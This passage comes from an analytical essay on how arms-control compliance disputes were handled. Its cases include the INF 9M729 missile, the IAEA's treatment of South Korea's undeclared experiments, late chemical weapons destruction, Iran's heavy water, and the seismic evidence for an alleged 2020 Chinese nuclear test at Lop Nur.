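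Washington demanded only a way to tell the missiles apart, and Moscow had strong reason to accept, because a formal dispute would have threatened its plan to maintain its warhead numbers. Podvig and Woolf infer from the outcome that the United States made a political decision not to pursue the matter. Their account shows that a commission can keep a treaty running when neither side wants a dispute. It could equally support the old complaint that private consultation lets governments excuse breaches they would rather not confront.

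### The missile Washington would not name

The dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile arose from a gap in the INF Treaty. The ban started at a range of 500 km and covered only ground-launched missiles, so similar missiles on ships and aircraft were legal. A country could legally test a ship-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land, even over a long distance, but it could not then put the same missile on a mobile ground launcher.

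American officials believed that Russia had first flown the missile more than 500 km from a fixed launcher and then tested it over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test could look legal by itself. Together, they showed a violation only if both launchers had fired the same missile, which Russia apparently denied.

Inspectors could not help, because treaty inspections had ended in 2001, ten years after the two sides finished destroying the missiles they had in 1987. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) treats this as a warning against letting verification lapse because relations have improved.

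The United States raised the 9M729 missile privately with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014. President Barack Obama also wrote to President Vladimir Putin to propose talks. The INF Treaty's own commission did not take up the issue until November 2016, at what was its first meeting since 2003, according to *Can the INF Treaty Survive?* (Thielmann 2017). Graybeal had advised governments in 1979 to use private political channels to reinforce a commission, not to replace it, but Washington and Moscow used other channels for more than three years before they turned to the commission.

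Moscow denied the charge throughout and complained that it had seen no evidence. Washington said it had provided "more than enough information for the Russian side to identify the missile", and Podvig and Woolf think it virtually certain that the Russians knew which missile it meant. But Washington did not publicly name the 9M729 until late 2017 or describe the alleged tests until November 2018. It showed its evidence to some NATO allies but never gave Russia or the public the proof that the two launchers had fired the same missile. In February 2014 Schneider judged from press reports and photographs that the missile was "almost certainly" the R-500, but Washington later named a different one.

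The Obama administration wanted Russia to admit the violation, even as an inadvertent one, and correct it. Russia was not ready to admit anything and said it did not know what would satisfy the Americans. The demand for an admission was harder to meet than the demands in several disputes settled in the 1970s, when a government could change its behaviour and still deny that it had done wrong.

Russia also made three counter-accusations. It said the United States was using banned types of missile as targets in missile defence tests, and that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile. It also objected to land-based launchers for missile defence interceptors in Romania and, later, Poland. US Navy ships fired Tomahawk cruise missiles from the same model of launcher, the MK-41, so Russia argued that the land-based ones could fire them too.

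Washington rejected all three charges. They were convenient for Moscow, but it had not invented all of them in reply. It had raised the targets and the drones as early as 2000–2001. Thielmann thought Russia regarded the launchers as its strongest case. He suggested letting Russian inspectors examine them in return for American visits to the suspect Russian missiles. This would have tested both accusations without requiring either government to admit a violation first.

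The treaty ended on 2 August 2019 without such an exchange. In February 2017 *The New York Times* reported that Russia had deployed the missile. The Trump administration declared Russia in material breach in December 2018 and gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019.

### Commitment, proof or resolve

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | RS-24 | 9M729 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What both sides accepted as fact | The radar's location and direction | The missile was almost identical to the Topol-M | Almost nothing about the disputed tests |
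| What Washington disclosed | The location and direction, publicly | Nothing needed disclosing | The missile's name and the alleged tests, but not the proof |
| Where they discussed it | The commission and high-level diplomacy | The commission | Mostly outside the commission |
| What Washington demanded | Dismantle the radar | Mark the missile and launcher | Admit the breach and correct it |
| What Moscow stood to lose | START and the ABM Treaty | A way to keep up its warhead numbers | A treaty it already disliked |
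| Result | Moscow gave way after six years | No formal dispute | The treaty ended after six years |

Podvig and Woolf conclude that the parties' commitment to arms control matters most in resolving compliance disputes, more than technical proof. The RS-24 missile is the best support for this conclusion, because the facts pointed to a significant breach, yet no dispute followed because neither government wanted one. The main facts about the Krasnoyarsk radar were clear years before Moscow gave way, which it did when it had a strong reason to want START.

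Their argument would be circular if a dispute ending well were the only evidence of commitment, but there is independent evidence about Russia's commitment to the INF Treaty. Schneider records that in 2007, years before Washington made its accusation, Russia's defence minister called the treaty a "Cold War relic", and the chief of its general staff and Putin threatened to leave it.

The Krasnoyarsk and 9M729 cases cannot show whether public evidence or a reason to settle mattered more. The Soviets had both at Krasnoyarsk, while Russia had neither when it denied the charge about the 9M729. Releasing the evidence about the 9M729 might not have changed Moscow's mind, but it would have made denial more difficult. The RS-24 case shows that political will can prevent a dispute, but it does not show that political will can make a country obey the rule.

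Two studies from the National Institute for Public Policy give more weight to American resolve. Koch and colleagues argue that Moscow built the Krasnoyarsk radar expecting the Americans to detect it but assuming it could tolerate their response. They argue that the Soviets eventually gave in because the Americans persisted, but concede that the Soviets might have resisted longer without Gorbachev.

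Schneider blames decades of American credulity for Russian violations, which he says the Obama administration largely ignored. He cites a dispute that began in December 1993, when Russia refused to let American inspectors fully examine a missile leaving its factory at Votkinsk. The dispute ended with an agreement that gave the inspectors a more limited right to scan missile containers. But this concession came some twenty years before the accusation about the cruise missile, so it is weak evidence of why Moscow built the missile.

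In both disputes Washington made a public accusation about a year after its first private complaint, and each dispute lasted about six years, so delay in accusing Russia does not explain the different outcomes either. Over the 9M729, however, Washington took years to specify the charge and to use the treaty's commission. Schneider points out that a congressman had asked the administration about Russian compliance in 2012, and that the administration's report that August did not mention his concerns. An earlier complaint might have reached Moscow before it deployed the missile.

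Russia may have cheated rather than withdrawn openly because it expected a weak response. Schneider argues that withdrawal would have brought international criticism and freed the United States to build the same kind of missile. By developing the missile secretly, Russia avoided both for as long as Washington was unable or unwilling to prove its case. But once the dispute was public, Washington's threat to end the treaty was weak, because Russia's leaders had been threatening to end it themselves.

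A stronger threat would have put at risk something Moscow wanted. Putin had reportedly urged President Trump to extend New START by five years, and Moscow also wanted limits on American missile defences. In 2017, Thielmann proposed linking negotiations on both subjects to the INF dispute, as Washington and Moscow had done in the 1980s.

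## How have international inspectorates handled minor breaches?

In the disputes between Washington and Moscow, each government judged the other's conduct. Treaties with many members usually leave that judgement to a committee of states, and some have an inspectorate to establish the facts first. In 2022 Robert Hughes, a physicist at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, compared how states had responded to breaches of three such treaties, including a minor case and a grave one under each.

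| Treaty | Minor case | Grave case |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Cuba's charge that the United States had spread a crop pest | The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Late destruction of declared stockpiles | Syria's use of chemical weapons |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | South Korea's undeclared experiments | Iraq's secret weapons programme |

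Hughes found that states followed the procedure in the treaty when a breach was grave, but in every minor case they consulted and cooperated with the accused state, whatever the treaty prescribed. He also found that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and their allies were practically immune from punishment. Each of the five can veto a Council decision, and Russia vetoed action against its ally Syria over chemical attacks.

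Three out of three minor cases is weak evidence for a general rule. If only 37% of minor breaches led to consultation, three randomly chosen cases would all show it about 5% of the time, and these cases were not chosen at random. The two findings are also hard to separate. The states accused in the minor cases were the United States, Russia, Libya and South Korea, an American ally, so only Libya lacked a permanent member's protection. Nobody established that the act Cuba complained of took place.

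### How a breach reaches the Board

The wording of the IAEA's statute suggests that reporting is automatic. Inspectors report "any non-compliance" to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds noncompliance, it tells the state to correct it and reports the matter to the Security Council. The safeguards agreements that states sign give the Board more discretion. If the Board finds that inspectors cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons, it "may" report to the Council.

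*Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) describes several stages, not mentioned in the IAEA's statute, at which a discrepancy can be resolved before it reaches the Board. An inspector who finds something odd first raises it with the plant's operator or a national official. If that fails, the safeguards department in Vienna writes to the government. The head of the department gives the director general a monthly list of discrepancies, most of which have ordinary causes such as broken equipment. The director general can then call in the state's ambassador or visit its capital before telling the Board.

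These steps let a state correct an innocent mistake without a public record, but they can also help a guilty state. Olli Heinonen, who later ran the safeguards department, told Findlay that Mohamed ElBaradei, director general from 1997 to 2009, sometimes postponed reports to the Board. Heinonen said this gave the guilty party time to fix the problem before further inspections.

Whether inspectors escalate a case depends on more than the amount of material involved. In 1993 they identified a 60 g difference between the nuclear material North Korea had reported and what they had found, which was below the usual cut-off of 100 g. The staff argued about it but told the director general, because they strongly suspected that more material existed and North Korea had been evasive.

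IAEA member states have never agreed on a definition of noncompliance. Since 2003 the agency's staff have not felt bound to use the word in their reports, which leaves the Board to decide whether it applies. Findlay approves of this arrangement because he expects any definition to fail in the marginal cases where it would be most needed. By 2015 the staff had reported eight states to the Board, which found six in noncompliance (Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria) and made no such finding against South Korea or Egypt.

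### South Korea's experiments

South Korea accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material in 1975. In February 2004 it brought into force an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that requires fuller declarations and gives inspectors wider access. On 23 August 2004, with its first declaration under the protocol, it told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. The government said it had found out only in June 2004.

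Inspectors arrived within a week and made two more visits that autumn. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), which ElBaradei sent to the Board on 11 November, describes four kinds of unreported work:

| Work | Date | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–81 | 700 g of uranium oxide, which yielded a very small amount of barely enriched uranium |
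| Plutonium separation | 1981–82 | 2.5 kg of depleted uranium, irradiated for 82 days to make about 0.7 g of plutonium |
| Production of uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg of natural uranium metal |
| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal, which yielded 200 mg enriched to 10% on average and up to 77% |

These quantities were tiny for a bomb. The 0.7 g of plutonium is less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity (8 kg), and South Korea thought its scientists had recovered less than 40 mg of it in solution. The 200 mg of enriched uranium contained about 20 mg of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity for highly enriched uranium (25 kg of uranium-235). But enrichment and plutonium separation are the two ways to make material for a bomb, and a laboratory that can do either on a small scale has learned something that would be useful in a weapons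 program.

South Korea volunteered information about its laser experiments, but inspectors had been investigating the plutonium for years. In November 1997 they found two particles containing plutonium in samples from shielded rooms at a research reactor in Seoul. The sampling technique was fairly new, so they treated the result with caution. When they asked about it in December 1999, South Korea did not admit to separating any plutonium. Later samples confirmed the result in October 2003, and South Korea acknowledged the experiment the following March. It had told the IAEA in May 1982 that the fuel used in the experiment was still in the reactor, although scientists had already begun dissolving it, and in 1983 it wrote the fuel off as never irradiated.

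South Korea also twice refused to let inspectors visit its laser laboratory, in December 2002 and April 2003. The inspectors had requested these as voluntary visits, before the protocol gave them stronger rights. They entered the laboratory in March 2004 but could not take samples, and officials still maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material. The chemical enrichment became known only in October 2004, after inspectors asked about information in open sources.

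The South Korean government said it had neither known about nor authorised any of this work. According to the IAEA, South Korea stated that only the institute's president had approved the laser work, which involved about 14 scientists. At least ten related experiments took place between 1993 and 2000. The state had the duty to report, so the government's claim was relevant to its intent but not to whether South Korea had broken its agreement.

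By then, inspectors could not answer some questions. South Korea had dismantled its uranium metal laboratories in 1994, so inspectors could not confirm how much metal the laboratories had made. Material said to have come from a Korean coal mine turned out to be depleted uranium, which is produced by enrichment, not mined.

In his report, ElBaradei called the failures "a matter of serious concern" but said that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. On 26 November the Board agreed on a conclusion read by its chair, rather than adopting a resolution (IAEA 2004). In the conclusion, the Board repeated these points and welcomed South Korea's "active cooperation", without using the word "non-compliance". It did not report the case to the Security Council.

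### Unequal treatment

Pierre Goldschmidt (2009), who headed the safeguards department when the Board considered South Korea, argues in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that the Board treated similar cases unequally. He thinks that hiding nuclear material and activities for years is noncompliance even if the amounts are small. ElBaradei had reported that Libya and Iran were in "breach" of their obligation to comply, but that South Korea had "failed to report" as its obligations required. Goldschmidt sees no legal difference between the two wordings.

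Egypt's case followed in February 2005. Egypt had not declared 67 kg of a uranium compound, 3 kg of uranium metal, some imported fuel rods, or experiments that continued until 2003. It said it had been unsure of its duties regarding small research quantities. The Board again adopted no resolution. Goldschmidt points out that Iran had tested centrifuges with "only" 1.6 kg of uranium gas and that the Board had not thought this trivial. He concedes that, unlike Iran, neither Egypt nor South Korea showed signs of military involvement or a policy of concealment.

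Romania's case makes the inconsistency harder to explain. In 1992 its new government volunteered to the IAEA that the communist regime had separated about 0.1 g of plutonium. The matter was resolved by the time the director general told the Board, but the Board still found noncompliance and informed the Security Council.

Politics helped keep South Korea from being reported to the Security Council. Seoul was taking part in six-nation talks on North Korea's weapons, and the Board had not yet found Iran in noncompliance for much more serious breaches. Findlay reports that Washington was divided. The State Department's Korea desk did not want an ally treated like Iran, while the senior official John Bolton suggested that a report could show that South Korea was not seeking a bomb. Some suspected that he wanted a precedent to use against Iran. At the Board, the American ambassador argued that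 the violation was not worth reporting.

ElBaradei argued in his defence that different degrees of noncompliance call for different treatment. South Korea had come forward, opened its laboratories and corrected its records. Rewarding this makes practical sense, because a state that has hidden an experiment will disclose it only if the penalty for disclosure is smaller than the penalty for being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught. If that chance is 30%, the penalty for owning up has to be less than 30% of the penalty for being caught. Leniency therefore matters most where monitoring is weak. But South Korea's disclosure was only partly voluntary, because the protocol required a fuller declaration and inspectors already had evidence of the plutonium.

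The Board could also have declared the breach without punishing it, as it did with Libya in March 2004. After Libya admitted to a secret weapons programme, the Board found it in noncompliance but reported the case to the Council "for information purposes only" and commended Libya for its cooperation. No new sanctions followed, and the United States began to lift its own. Goldschmidt wants the Board to do the same, belatedly, for South Korea and Egypt. He also wants it to treat any future special report on a state as a report of noncompliance unless otherwise stated in the report.

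This would reward disclosure while keeping the record accurate, and it would have deprived Iran of an argument. Iran complained that the Board had no legal basis for reporting it to the Council, and Goldschmidt thinks the lenient treatment of South Korea and Egypt added to the confusion. But the Board cannot control what the Council does with the information, so a government considering disclosure might not trust a promise that nothing will follow.

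### Late destruction of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave its members until April 2007 to destroy their stockpiles and allowed an extension of at most five years. By the final deadline of 29 April 2012, the United States had destroyed roughly 90% of the approximately 28,000 tonnes it had declared, and Russia had destroyed little more than 60% of its approximately 40,000 tonnes. Libya also missed the deadline, after equipment failure and civil war stopped its work.

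All three states had announced in advance that they would be late, so they could not deny it and could dispute only what it meant. Both large possessors blamed cost and technical difficulty, and both were still destroying weapons under international inspection. Ifft counts missed deadlines as technical violations and notes that the convention sends cases "of particular gravity" to the United Nations.

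In December 2011 the convention's members voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, for an arrangement that avoided a finding of noncompliance. The late states had to finish destroying their weapons as soon as possible, submit a plan with a completion date, report regularly on progress and accept visits to their destruction sites. The decision stated that the delay was unrelated to their commitment to disarm. Masahiko Asada, a Japanese international lawyer, has called this an informal noncompliance procedure. David Koplow, an American lawyer, called the United States' delay a violation.

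Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023, eleven years late. The arrangement eventually achieved the treaty's purpose, and a harsher one could hardly have sped up the incineration. But it suits a breach that everyone can watch shrinking, and a state with a hidden stockpile would have no progress to report.

### Cuba's complaint

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A state that suspects a breach can ask for consultations among the members or complain to the Security Council. Cuba chose consultations in 1997, which avoided the Security Council, where the United States had a veto.

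Cuba alleged that an American crop-dusting plane had released *Thrips palmi*, an insect that attacks potatoes and other crops, while crossing the island in October 1996. Farmers found the insects two months later. The United States replied that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner nearby and released smoke to show his position. The insect was already spreading in the Caribbean, so it could also have reached Cuba without anyone releasing it.

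The members met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August 1997, ten months after the flight. Findlay writes that they concluded the complaint had no substance. The chairman, the British ambassador Ian Soutar, was more cautious in his report that December, saying that the technical complexity and the passage of time had made a definitive conclusion impossible. Most of the governments that sent in comments saw no link between the plane and the insects. Consultation gave Cuba a hearing and spared the United States a formal accusation, but it could not make up for the fact that nobody had examined the plane or sampled the fields at the time.

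### A little too much heavy water

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers restricted Iran's stock of heavy water, which some reactors use to make plutonium from natural uranium. The deal put Iran's needs at an "estimated" 130 tonnes and required it to offer any excess for export. The word "estimated" left Iran room to argue that 130 tonnes was not a strict limit.

On 17 February 2016 inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes of heavy water in Iran, 0.7% over the 130-tonne limit in the 2015 nuclear deal. Within a week Iran had shipped out 20 tonnes. On 8 November inspectors measured 130.1 tonnes. A weighing error of one part in a thousand could have produced this excess, but it was the second in a year, and the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, expressed concern. Iran sent 11 tonnes to Oman by early December.

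The extra water had no immediate military use, because Iran had already removed the core of its heavy-water reactor and filled it with concrete. No party used the deal's formal remedy, a procedure that could end in the return of all UN sanctions. The American government stressed that Iran had not tried to hide the excess. Critics replied that the United States had encouraged overproduction by agreeing in April to buy 32 tonnes of heavy water for about $8.6 million. Iran's much larger breaches began in 2019, after the United States left the deal.

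### Tolerated and referred cases

| Case | Scale | Hidden? | Cooperation once exposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1992 | 0.1 g of plutonium | Yes, by the previous regime | Full | Noncompliance, Council informed |
| Libya, 2004 | Weapons programme | Yes | Full | Noncompliance, Council informed |
| Iran, 2003–06 | Hundreds of kilograms of uranium | Yes | Partial, then reduced | Noncompliance, later reported to the Council |
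| South Korea, 2004 | Under 1 g of plutonium, 200 mg of enriched uranium | In part | Good | No finding |
| Egypt, 2005 | Tens of kilograms of uranium compounds | Undeclared, but partly published | Good | No finding |
| Late chemical destruction, 2012 | Thousands of tonnes | No | Good | Special arrangement |
| Iran's heavy water, 2016 | Up to 0.9 tonnes over | No | Good | Expression of concern |

Quantity alone explains little about the outcomes. Russia still had some 15,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when its deadline passed, and nobody punished it, while Romania's tenth of a gram led to a formal finding. Concealment fits the outcomes better, since the states avoided a finding in both cases where the breach was openly visible. South Korea is an exception because it also avoided a finding, even though it had filed false reports and denied using nuclear material in its laser work.

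Repetition helped bring cases to the Board but did not determine how the Board responded. Goldschmidt thinks that none of Egypt's failures alone would have justified a special report, but that their number and duration did. South Korea's experiments also spanned two decades.

Iran's earlier case gives the best evidence that cooperation matters, because Iran's behaviour changed while the old breaches stayed the same. When ElBaradei described the breaches to the Board in November 2003, Iran had just promised to suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol, and the Board made no finding of noncompliance. In August 2005 a new Iranian government resumed converting uranium. The next month the Board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, that the breaches were noncompliance, and it reported Iran to the Council in February 2006. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors had also learned more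 in the meantime. The Board found Romania and Libya in noncompliance even though they cooperated, but their cooperation spared them punishment.

Alliances probably helped South Korea, but they cannot explain why Washington tolerated Iran's excess heavy water. The Obama administration wanted to preserve the nuclear deal, just as American and Russian officials had wanted to preserve START when they settled the RS-24 dispute with a red box. A state without powerful allies can still get lenient treatment if the other parties value the agreement enough. No permanent member of the Security Council received a formal penalty in any of these cases.

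## What happens when the evidence lies at the limit of detection?

Inspectors could weigh the undeclared material they found in South Korea and the excess heavy water they found in Iran. For an underground explosion in another country, governments often have little evidence except the vibrations that reach their seismometers. In the 1980s, Washington and Moscow argued over the size of Soviet nuclear explosions that nobody denied. In 2026, Washington and Beijing argued over whether a faint signal from western China had been a nuclear explosion at all.

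### From magnitude to yield

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited American and Soviet underground tests with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons of TNT, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Mutual distrust and allegations of cheating kept the treaty out of force until 1990, according to SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a study by Philipp Rombach for a German foreign policy institute. In the meantime, each side conducted about 300 more underground tests.

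To estimate the yield of a distant explosion, seismologists start with its compressional wave, which squeezes and stretches the rock as it passes. They measure the height of the wave at many stations, correct for distance and average the results to get a magnitude. The scale is logarithmic, so a wave ten times as high adds one unit. They then convert the magnitude m into a yield Y, in kilotons, with a formula fitted to earlier explosions of known size. For hard rock at the American test site in Nevada, a standard version is:

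m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

A magnitude of 6.08 gives a yield of about 460 kilotons, three times the limit.

But this formula works only for ground like Nevada's, where the hot upper mantle absorbs much of the wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that absorbs much less, so the same explosion registers as larger at distant stations. Seismologists later fitted a separate formula for Semipalatinsk, m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, which puts a magnitude of 6.08 at about 149 kilotons, within the legal limit.

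American analysts knew about the difference and subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes before applying the Nevada formula. They disagreed about how large it should be, and the answer mattered a great deal:

| Correction to a magnitude of 6.08 | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|
| None | 460 |
| 0.2 | 260 |
| 0.4 | 150 |

A correction that was too small would inflate the estimate for every test at the site, so more tests would not have exposed the mistake, just as more months of data do not reveal a biased scale in a plutonium plant. The estimates also had random errors. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, a test of exactly 150 kilotons might appear as anything from 100 to 225. A country that often tested close to the limit would therefore seem to exceed it about half the time, even if analysts used the right correction. In 1988 Congress's Office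 of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance.

### Two explosions of known size

The best way to settle the correction was to record explosions at Semipalatinsk whose yields the Americans knew. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of posts on a specialist blog, describes the treaty as stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. Suspicion of cheating was therefore delaying the exchange of data that could have been used to check whether the suspicion was justified.

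The two governments avoided this problem in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. American scientists went to Semipalatinsk to measure a Soviet test, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. The American method used an electrical cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. This measurement did not depend on how well the mantle carried waves to distant stations. Seismologists also recorded both explosions from afar, so they could compare the magnitude of a Soviet test with a yield that Americans had measured at the site.

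The explosion gave both sides a common reference point and showed that each would let the other's scientists work at its most secret sites. But one explosion could not prove that every earlier Soviet test had been legal, and its own yield was known only by measurement. A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to make similar measurements at the other's larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December.

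In 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced that vegetation from South-East Asia contained fungal poisons, which the United States took as evidence that the Soviet Union or its allies were using toxic weapons. Refugees had described a yellow substance, which became known as "yellow rain", falling from aircraft. Independent scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, then found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen and traced them to wild honeybees, which leave the nest in swarms to defecate. Later laboratory tests mostly failed to find the poisons, but the United States never withdrew the accusation.

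### A faint signal from Lop Nur

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions instead of limiting their size. China and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and it has never entered into force. Signatories still have a duty not to undermine its purpose.

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He added that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had muffled its explosions to hide them. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American charge that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China had "probably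 carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before.

Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from China's test site at Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion", according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

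On 6 February the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO, 2026), which runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, reported that its network had detected no event on 22 June 2020 "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that closer analysis had not changed this finding. On 17 February the CTBTO (2026) reported that the network had detected two very small seismic events on 22 June 2020, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. These events were far below that level, so the CTBTO could not tell what had caused them.

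The two statements can both be true, because a station can record a signal that is too weak to identify. But the earlier one was easy to mistake for a finding that no test had taken place. Batool (2026), for example, writes in *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* that the CTBTO "publicly rejected the claim". A network that can reliably identify only explosions of 500 tonnes or more cannot rule out one of 10 tonnes. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a comment for a Japanese foreign policy institute, says it is unclear why the CTBTO took eleven days to mention the signals.

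The 500-tonne figure is also only a general guide. Liang cites researchers at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, who think old recordings from a known test site could help the network detect new explosions there of a few tonnes or less. Seismologists can search new data for the wave pattern found in the old recordings, even when background noise nearly hides it.

### What the seismologists found

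NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, analysed the signal independently. Liang reports that it found compressional waves that were strong relative to the shear waves, which move rock from side to side. Explosions tend to produce this pattern because they push outwards in every direction, while earthquakes come from rock sliding along a fault. But natural earthquakes can look similar, particularly when the data come from a single good station, as they did here. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute that a nuclear test had taken place.

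The location was uncertain too. Rombach places the event beneath the test site, while Osugi, using the CTBTO's coordinates, places both events well over 100 km away. Rombach thinks the two signals came from the same place, where an explosion was followed by the collapse of the cavity around it, but the CTBTO's coordinates are about 59 km apart. Exact coordinates would rule out his explanation, but these are probably inexact, because NORSAR warned that the data could not fix the location precisely. The coordinates therefore do little to confirm or refute the charge.

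The seismologist Ivan Kitov searched the network's data again by comparing new signals with recordings of 76 earlier events in the region, a method that can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports that the computer found 30 weak events between 21 and 23 June, 12 of them on the 22nd. Most happened at times of day that suggested mining or other industry, and Kitov did not identify any as a nuclear test. No analyst had checked these automatic detections, so they cannot clear China, but they show how many small events an accuser has to rule out when the threshold falls.

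Seismologists can tell earthquakes from explosions much better when the signal from the same area is stronger. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event near the test site resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past Chinese tests. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, an event of 4.8 produces waves roughly a hundred times as high as one of 2.75.

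### An explosion in a cavity

Yeaw estimated the yield at about 10 tons if the explosion was "coupled", meaning that solid rock surrounded the device. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi. But DiNanno alleged that China had used decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity. Much of the energy then raises the pressure of the gas in the cavity, so less of it shakes the rock.

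Liang summarises what the American National Academies reported about decoupling in 2012. The strongest effect on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. In other rock they expected a factor of 20 to 40. Kitov adds that chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities achieved only 5 to 10. Multiplying the apparent yield by these factors gives very different explosions for the same signal:

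| Where the device exploded | Reduction factor | Actual yield if it looked like 3 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 15 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In solid rock | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| In a tunnel-like cavity | 5–10 | 15–30 | 50–100 | 75–150 |
| In a large cavity in rock | 20–40 | 60–120 | 200–400 | 300–600 |
| In a large cavity in salt | 70 | 210 | 700 | 1,050 |

The bottom row probably doesn't apply. Liang notes that China's past tests at Lop Nur took place in granite or other rock. However, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Rodgers and Bermudez consider the area suitable for decoupling because it includes a salt lake.

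Rombach argues that the explosion was probably nuclear because a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes would exceed that of the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments. However, the yield is that large only if China decoupled the explosion by setting it off in a cavity, and the main seismic evidence for decoupling is his reading of the second signal as a collapse. Without a cavity, the same signal fits an explosion of about 10 tonnes, which could have been chemical, or a small earthquake. Rombach calls the evidence inconclusive.

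A decoupled test also takes a lot of digging. Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton test would require a cavity about 20 m in radius. If the volume needed is proportional to the yield, hiding 300 tonnes would require about 10,000 cubic metres, or four Olympic swimming pools. CSIS compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nur from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. The analysts did not treat this as proof of innocence. China could have used another part of the site, workers could have dug the cavity before March, or the test could have left nothing visible on the surface.

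Radioactive gas would be better evidence, because earthquakes and chemical explosions do not produce fresh fission products. Kitov notes that gas can escape through cracks in hard rock even when seismometers cannot detect the explosion. Osugi writes that nobody has announced finding such gas. A well-sealed test might have released none, so the lack of announced findings is only modest evidence against the American claim.

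### The case for believing it

Christopher Ford, who held DiNanno's job in the first Trump administration, finds the accusation highly credible. In *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, Ford (2026) argues that officials must be relying on more than seismic data. They spoke of Chinese preparations for tests and gave the intended yields, information that a seismometer in Kazakhstan could not have provided.

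Ford also points out that the suspicion predates the event. The State Department's 2020 compliance report, drafted before 22 June of that year, described extensive digging at Lop Nur, steel chambers for containing explosions and possible preparations to use the site year-round. It also said that China had often blocked data from monitoring stations on its territory. A classified annex, which Ford helped prepare and cannot discuss, contained more information.

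*Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, adds that members of Congress with access to secret intelligence had not disputed the assessments. PISM takes this as a sign that the agencies were confident. But it notes that in 1997 the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test.

Ford's argument is strongest on preparations. If American intelligence learned in advance that China planned a test, even a weak signal at the right time and place would be good evidence that the test took place. But outsiders cannot check what the agencies knew or when. The earlier suspicions are weaker support, because a government that already expects cheating is more likely to read an ambiguous signal as a test. Ford is also not a neutral witness, since he has argued for years that the United States should carry out small nuclear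 tests of its own.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume testing. Rombach argues that if Beijing does not answer transparently, there will be strong grounds for concluding that it carried out a test. This gives too much weight to silence, because China is secretive about its whole nuclear programme and would have reasons to keep foreigners away from Lop Nur whether or not it had tested there. It also declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the American test site, although such a visit would have revealed nothing about China's own site.

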